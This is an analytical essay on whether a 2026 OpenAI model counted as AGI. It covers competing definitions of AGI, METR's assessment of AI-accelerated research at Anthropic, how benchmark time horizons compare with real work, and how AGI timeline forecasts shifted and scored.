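The most impressive evidence of what OpenAI's systems could do came on 8 September, five days after the launch, when the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The equations describe how fluids flow. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*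 (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

However, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) explains that a more capable internal model, not Astra, produced the proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore better evidence for Brockman's looser claim that AGI was arriving at about this time than for Huang's claim about Astra.

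Astra also contributed to mathematical results, including one on the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. In 2023, Bubeck proposed testing whether AI could prove theorems that human mathematicians could not, and OpenAI's systems seem to have passed that test. Goertzel's remark that AI lacks a creative spark is therefore hard to accept as a general description of AI in 2026.

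But proofs can be checked, so ten thousand agents can each try a different idea and keep the one that works. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore weak evidence about how well Astra would handle a customer complaint or plan a budget.

### When people disagree about the word

AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or specified a test for it, so it assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. Turing's imitation game, for example, requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. The Wozniak coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Nilsson employment test requires a machine to be able to do the jobs people are paid for. For some tests, including Turing's, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Researchers had not evaluated Astra directly on some of the other abilities the tests require.

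With no agreed test, whether Astra counts depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Can do an open-ended range of tasks it was not directly trained for | Yes, as models could by 2023 |
| Gets top marks in professional exams across many fields | Probably |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Learns any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Only shown for small games |
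| Learns and reasons better than people after reading far less | No |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds the first view. He told Musser that AGI came with language, so he accepts that AGI exists but does not credit Astra with its arrival. Huang and Nvidia have used the second definition, according to Fox Business. The third is in OpenAI's charter. The fourth comes from ARC Prize, which called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. The last is close to the standard of Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who objects that today's models have to consume the entire internet. Because their definitions differ, Bach and Huang could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

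Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thinks the charter's definition also contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and social priorities determine which work counts as economically valuable. She told Information Age that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra by, so she did not believe it was AGI. The same reasoning would also prevent anyone from concluding that Astra was not AGI.

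The consulting firm Forrester took the opposite approach in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accepting the claim because Astra met criteria that Forrester had written in August 2025. Writing the criteria in advance prevented Forrester from adjusting them to suit the model, but others need not adopt them. Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester replied that several of the tasks would require something more like superintelligence.

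Other disagreements were about what Astra could do, and evidence could settle them. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old could. That is a clear prediction, and a safe one given the record of earlier models. Researchers could also test Astra against OpenAI's charter definition of AGI by measuring how often it outperforms people at their jobs. OpenAI had its own test of economically valuable work, but Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials did not include it.

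### Whether the next three months bore it out

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that by October some outside researchers, including people who create benchmarks, thought Astra's record scores owed more to heavy prompt optimisation than to general intelligence. For instance, OpenAI had given Astra extra instructions about writing clean code on Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, though it said it had not tuned them for the test. The criticism is fair for scores that OpenAI measured itself, but much weaker for the 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize obtained with the same basic setup it offers every developer.

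Users confirmed some of what the launch video had shown. Willison felt an inflection point that autumn because of progress in 3D modelling and making games, but it was his third in a year.

The evidence on computer use was more mixed. One of the two best agents in Kerboua and colleagues' web tests, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, a later but smaller relative of Astra, failed more than a third of the tasks, so a person who delegated such tasks would have to check all of them. METR's November tests were also mixed, with very long time horizons on software but weak results on some work that depended on judgement.

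These results fit the impression at launch that AI had become much more capable, especially in mathematics, coding and unfamiliar games, but they do not support the idea that one model crossed the threshold to AGI in September. Brockman had suggested before the launch that the previous model or the next one might be the one to cross it. His suggestion fits the evidence better than Huang's announcement, although it is also much harder to prove wrong.

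## What staff inside the AI laboratories see and what the data show

OpenAI's staff were using GPT-6 Astra to look for security flaws before the public could try it. Staff at the AI laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models, normally use new models first, and they use some that are never released. Their impressions may therefore reflect information that outsiders lack, although they also have an interest in their employer's success. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released data, or let outsiders examine data, that help show how accurate those impressions are.

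### Stronger models and bigger budgets

When METR studied Anthropic that autumn, it could date each model from the day most employees gained access to it (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding unreleased models makes that argument much harder to defend. It also raises the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. The revision is small, but people should have very different expectations for next year depending on whether progress jumped once or has lastingly sped up.

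Staff also use AI on a scale that few customers can afford. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Some of what impresses staff may come from running many agents at once, and they can learn little from that about how the same model would perform for someone with an ordinary subscription.

Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have listened sooner, because people at the laboratories had been saying loudly that progress was speeding up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The insiders seem to have been more accurate about the direction, but a reliable number is harder to get from them.

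### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic has asked its staff how much more they get done with its models, partly to judge whether the models could soon automate research. In a forum post, wunan discusses the results in one Anthropic system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. The median heavy user reported getting twice as much done, while the mean was more than three times as much, so a few people must have given very large figures. Because developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, wunan did not believe the results.

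Staff reported an average gain of about fourfold from Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, they said in informal polls on the company's Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. They voted with emoji reactions, and Brinsa says METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

The figures of two, four and twelve are consistent with rapidly growing uplift, but they can't show how rapidly it grew. They came from different groups of people who were not all judging the same thing, and some may have counted work that was never worth doing by hand.

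In May 2026, METR criticised how Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because too few people had answered it and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

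METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By then, it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. From Anthropic's original evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do the whole job. Asking whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such a speedup.

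Readers could not check the survey themselves. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report only summarized the survey's results and relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own assessment of Anthropic drew on much better evidence. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development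 amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The most important published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

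The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Analysts who agree on every test result can therefore disagree about whether the pace of progress has barely increased or almost tripled, which is the problem Lewis raised about capability scales.

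When METR included models from all developers, the slope after October 2025 was only 1.4 times the earlier one. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to how fast AI in general is improving, since the best available model may come from any company.

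Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more at the start, in late 2025, and one researcher thought that hiring was the biggest factor. Anthropic's employees had no agreed view of how much was due to AI, so working with the models evidently did not settle the question.

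These findings apply to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI had also found acceleration on three measures, but those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, but had too little early data to rule it out.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose where the missing material had affected its conclusions, but said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

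Anthropic had been more reassuring in public than in private. In its published risk report in August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

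### Why faster people do not mean equally fast progress

Even if staff really were working 12 times faster, Anthropic's models were improving only twice as fast, partly because some parts of research did not speed up. A researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but were now trying far more ideas with AI's help. Each experiment may still have to wait for a training run, though, and someone has to decide what the results mean.

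*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found the same bottleneck across the company. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff were producing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts, and each person's output rose as they adopted new tools. But even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Instead, they were spending time building tools to keep track of the agents.

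Anthropic also reported that it was merging eight times as much code into its software. Kwa, writing in his own name, argues that this doesn't mean it is doing eight times as much research. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could produce only twice as much. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that much of the code now has less thought behind it, or wouldn't have seemed worth writing before.

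Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to how much faster the researchers would have to be. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from using more computing power for training and from better software, meaning new algorithms and designs. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. If software used to supply half of the total, it must advance three times as fast for the total to double. If it used to supply two-thirds, it must advance 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
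2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of the researchers' speed. They must then work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, researchers need to keep getting faster, and Cotra guesses that the gain they need by now is about tenfold.

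The first two steps can also be run forwards, from a reported speed-up to the progress it should produce:

| Researchers work | Software advances | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast |
| 4 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast |
| 12 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast |

A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are therefore compatible, especially after allowing for the easy ideas running out. Cotra says the match with the Slack polls is surprisingly good, but it does not confirm them, because the answer depends so much on the second step. To make software advance 2.5 times as fast, researchers need to be about six times faster if their work and computing power matter equally (an exponent of 0.5). They need to be less than four times faster if their work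 matters more (0.7), and about 21 times faster if it matters less (0.3). Nobody knows which exponent is right, so METR's estimate is compatible with staff exaggerating their speed threefold or not exaggerating at all.

### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimated how often the company's agents succeeded, without help, at research tasks its staff had given them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presented the result as a sign that AI development might speed up.

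The success rate varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A researcher who gave the agents five monitoring tasks would see them complete at least four about 72% of the time, compared with less than 2% of the time for five tasks writing serving code. Two colleagues using the same internal model could therefore easily form opposite opinions of it, both accurate for their own work.

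In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That could be true even though agents fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, because OpenAI did not say how often the intern would succeed at the longer tasks, and human direction can include a lot of help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Staff rarely used agents for high-level planning.

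OpenAI said its measurements fit many staff members' impression that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. But it did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as code output or the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although Google was automating some parts of it. AI was writing most of Google's production code by then, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Argon scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and greater investment by the company.

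In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called the use of AI to build its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Google had released newer models since the October report, so research could have sped up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing how much the researchers were using AI, which had already risen before October without changing the overall trend.

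The three companies' findings could all be correct. AI may have helped Anthropic's research more than Google's, and a smaller speed-up elsewhere would fit METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers combined. But each company decided what to measure and publish.

### METR's November update

METR also had to rebuild its public tests because the best models were solving nearly all of the old tasks, as its measurements of Opus 4.6 had shown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. It estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

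The size of this acceleration depends on the comparison. The doubling time is a little over half of the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, so by that standard the pace has nearly doubled. Compared with 2025, when the doubling time was about 135 days, the pace is only about 1.2 times as fast, and some of that difference could come from the change of tasks. The full title of the update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

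One of the open-ended tasks was to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR considers newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Both statements can be true if the bar is competence rather than usefulness. A test can be sensible and properly constructed without being one that METR, which designs tests professionally, would want to run. If that is the explanation, the headline finding that no design was useful describes the level of capability, which is still low for someone hoping to hand over research. The change over the year is evidence about the trend, and the models have clearly improved.

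It would be hard to say how fast they improved, because two verbal grades do not form a scale. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

### Benchmark horizons and real work

OpenAI's figures gave outsiders a rare chance to compare benchmarks with work inside a laboratory. The company said that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite, whose tasks were easier to do and to check. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is enormous, based on the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time. In his comparison, for the models the companies were using, the benchmark estimate of that length was 33 times the real-work figure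 at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

METR does not measure every model, and it says its results can appear some time after a release. Naam therefore used horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the best models available on 1 September, this method gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's real-work figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

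The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, it would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but METR's November measurements put the best models at about 40 hours, or one working week. The lower ratio fits those measurements better. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, which would imply a 50% horizon of about 33 hours.

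Some readers suggested to Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead. That could explain part of the gap between OpenAI's real-work figure and an estimate for the best models from any company, but not the 33-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's own models with OpenAI's own work. Naam did not have equally detailed data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing so little while warning that AI could soon double its pace of progress.

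The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions, while a colleague's request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. The hours may also not be comparable, because METR times people who are new to each task. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, a one-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's participants several hours. Naam is right that the benchmark horizon does not predict how long an agent can work reliably in an office, but METR never claimed it did.

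Another objection concerns impossible tasks. Some of the jobs that staff hand over may be impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea could never have worked. A few of these can have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours on tasks that are possible, and add some that are not:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
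|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | None, however short the task |

When 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can do that only on much shorter tasks. This alone would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but would shorten the 50% horizon by only a third. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, so the table shows only that Naam's ratio could be much smaller at a different success rate.

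OpenAI's other figures suggest that it is. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon in real work is probably a little over two hours. METR's estimate of a working week is nearly 20 times as long, though it covers the best models from any company. The gap is still large, and anyone who expected agents to do a week's office work unaided half of the time would be badly disappointed.

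Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. A constant share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without slowing its growth, so it would not explain this. But staff may have been giving the agents harder work as the models improved.

The rise from 23% to 46% between March and October gives a very different result. If success in real work falls with task length about as steeply as it does in METR's tests, the 50% horizon grew about 3.4-fold in those seven months. It therefore doubled every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. This is a rough calculation from two percentages, and staff may have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over. But it suggests that benchmarks could be about right on how quickly agents are improving even if they greatly overstate how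 much agents can do in a laboratory today.

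## How forecasts moved after each episode, and whether they improved

People who agree about what a new agent can do may still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because a timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level) depends on how fast they think AI is improving and how far it still has to go. If new systems mislead people about the trend, their timelines should shorten after an impressive release and lengthen again later. Many people published dated forecasts between 2022 and 2026, which show when they changed their minds and, for forecasts that looked about a year ahead, whether they were right.

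### What people were forecasting

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than a year of AI news does. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and again in 2023, after GPT-4. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second. For automating every occupation, the 50% dates were 2164 and 2116. The two questions describe almost the same achievement, but their 2023 dates were 69 years apart, about five times the 13-year change in the task forecast between surveys.

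The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a product that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

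The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI, sets a higher bar, requiring AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two of its forecasters still expect AI to reach that bar roughly two decades before the panel expects AGI, so definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The safest comparison is between a forecaster's current and earlier answers.

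### Shorter, longer, then shorter again

Early in 2025, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people in the field that AGI was close. By the end of the year, opinion had swung back, as Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). Opinion soon turned again. In July 2026, Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* named Claude Opus 4.5 as the key breakthrough behind the new optimism.

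Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have the clearest individual forecasting records. The table shows their median dates for AI that matches top experts, mostly from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

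| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ChatGPT | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the predicted date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later, according to Wiblin. *Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the site's forecasters still gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

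Part of the shift to later dates came from the passage of time. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, their median date moves a year later for every year without AGI. The Metaculus date moved 28 months later, but about a year of that was needed just to keep AGI equally far off.

Newspapers also exaggerated the change. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The scenario followed the timing its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Lifland and colleagues complain that several newspapers compared the old most likely date with a new median, which made the forecasters' shift to later dates look larger than it was.

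### What followed measurements and what followed mood

Measured progress did not slow when timelines lengthened. Wiblin notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at the faster pace it had reached with the first reasoning models, and that GPT-5 was on trend. If forecasters had only been extrapolating that trend, they would have had little reason to change their forecasts in late 2025.

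Wiblin also gave several technical reasons for their pessimism. Training models on mathematics and code had not made them good at jobs like booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to have come from giving them more time to think, which would soon become too expensive. Training them on hard problems also took an enormous amount of computing power relative to how much they learned. These were reasons to expect a slowdown, but they didn't show that one had begun, and Wiblin admitted he was not confident in the argument.

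By July, he had largely withdrawn the point about cost. An analysis of METR's tasks had found that running AI cost only about 3% as much as paying a person, even as the tasks got longer. Agents had also become useful without visible progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job), which many people had considered essential.

In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to his model and new evidence from METR's first trial that AI could slow developers down. Both were reasonable reasons to change it.

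The shorter forecasts in 2026 were more firmly based on measurement, but impressions contributed too. Kokotajlo and colleagues also forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had switched to METR's updated task suite, added new models and concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He had also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

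By a rough calculation, cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months if each doubling takes four months. That explains a little over a third of his roughly 18-month change. The true share may be smaller, because the group's model allows doublings to get faster over time.

Ryan Greenblatt also drew on both kinds of evidence when he revised his forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering), he raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's rival model had exceeded his expectations on benchmarks and elsewhere, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again.

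Greenblatt had also built his own scaffold and set agents to work on two software projects that would take a person at least three years. With an hour or two of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. He had expected the 50% time horizon on work this easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but he now thought it was about 20 times as long. He learned this by using the agents, since METR's suite was not designed to measure it. He also saw that the agents often made poor choices, and he thought their judgment was improving more slowly than their other abilities.

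Hands-on use can also lengthen timelines. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, estimates he has spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to edit transcripts, pick clips and help with essays. He found it so hard to get humanlike work from the models that he concluded AGI was further away.

### Forecasts that can already be scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2035, so shorter-term forecasts are the best available test of whether people are learning to judge the trend.

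The earliest useful set of forecasts comes from a tournament of 169 participants held between June and October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), AI models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters were further off than experts. The experts had put the chance of scores that high at only about 21%, 25% and 44% respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

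Forecasters did much better on benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) scored 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field, on their predictions for the end of that year:

| | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human reference = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
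| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The starting scores make the forecasts look slightly better than they were. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had reached about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Half of the forecasters expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030, but the group did not generally overestimate capability. They greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

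People with long AGI timelines did about as well in this survey as people with short ones. Two people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what those scores mean for AGI, so doing well in the survey is only weak evidence that someone's AGI date is better.

Some well-known forecasts were much too fast. In spring 2025, Elon Musk said that chatbots would become smarter than humans that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all code by the end of the year. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) points out that neither had happened by January 2026. *AI 2027* was also too fast, but by less. Its team estimated in April 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate to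 between 70% and 90%.

Most forecasts for 2026 predicted slower progress than occurred. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, even though she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. In January, Cotra (2026) predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up.

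By March, after METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and now guessed more than 100 hours, provided METR could measure it. In November, METR put the best models at about 40 hours, which would grow to roughly 50 by the end of December at METR's estimated rate. She was right to raise her forecast but seems to have raised it too far, and the projected horizon is not far above the top of her original range. This verdict is provisional because METR changed its tasks during the year.

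Her January forecast for the capability index has done better. She predicted a top score of 169. The best score in June was 162.5, and at 14 points a year it would reach 169.5 after another six months. Her mathematics forecast was less successful. She was about 80% sure that AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top journal could publish. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof almost certainly met that standard in September.

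Greenblatt forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which was probably too low, since METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. The miss is much smaller if his forecast is taken to apply to the whole field, for which METR's figure was 1.4 times.

Greenblatt was also unconvinced by Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he expected AI by then to succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a company's research engineer a full day. Models passed that level on METR's tasks in 2026, but on the real requests OpenAI's staff gave their agents, the 50% horizon was still only a little over two hours in October.

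The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more cautious. In April and May, its median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the best models in November had 80% horizons of about 7 to 10 hours.

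The experts' forecast amounted to a doubling every seven months, close to the average since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would have reached eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert did not expect this until 2030. Superforecasters expected it in 2028. Both groups apparently expected progress to slow, although it had recently been speeding up.

The panel had also made forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. This happened about a year after the survey. An even spread of that 60% over the years would have put only about 4% on the first year.

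Even Wiblin's careful review was soon out of date. In July, two months before the Navier–Stokes proof, he was a little surprised that AI had not achieved more in mathematics. He also thought Mythos was probably a single jump and that progress would then return to its old pace, though he stressed that he had only two data points. METR's later evidence from unreleased models points to a more lasting acceleration.

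Forecasters therefore did better on benchmarks in 2025 than in 2022, but many were too cautious again in 2026. These were different people answering different questions, and the 2022 participants forecast almost three years ahead instead of one. The scores therefore do not show that anyone's judgement improved.

### Overreaction, learning or contagion

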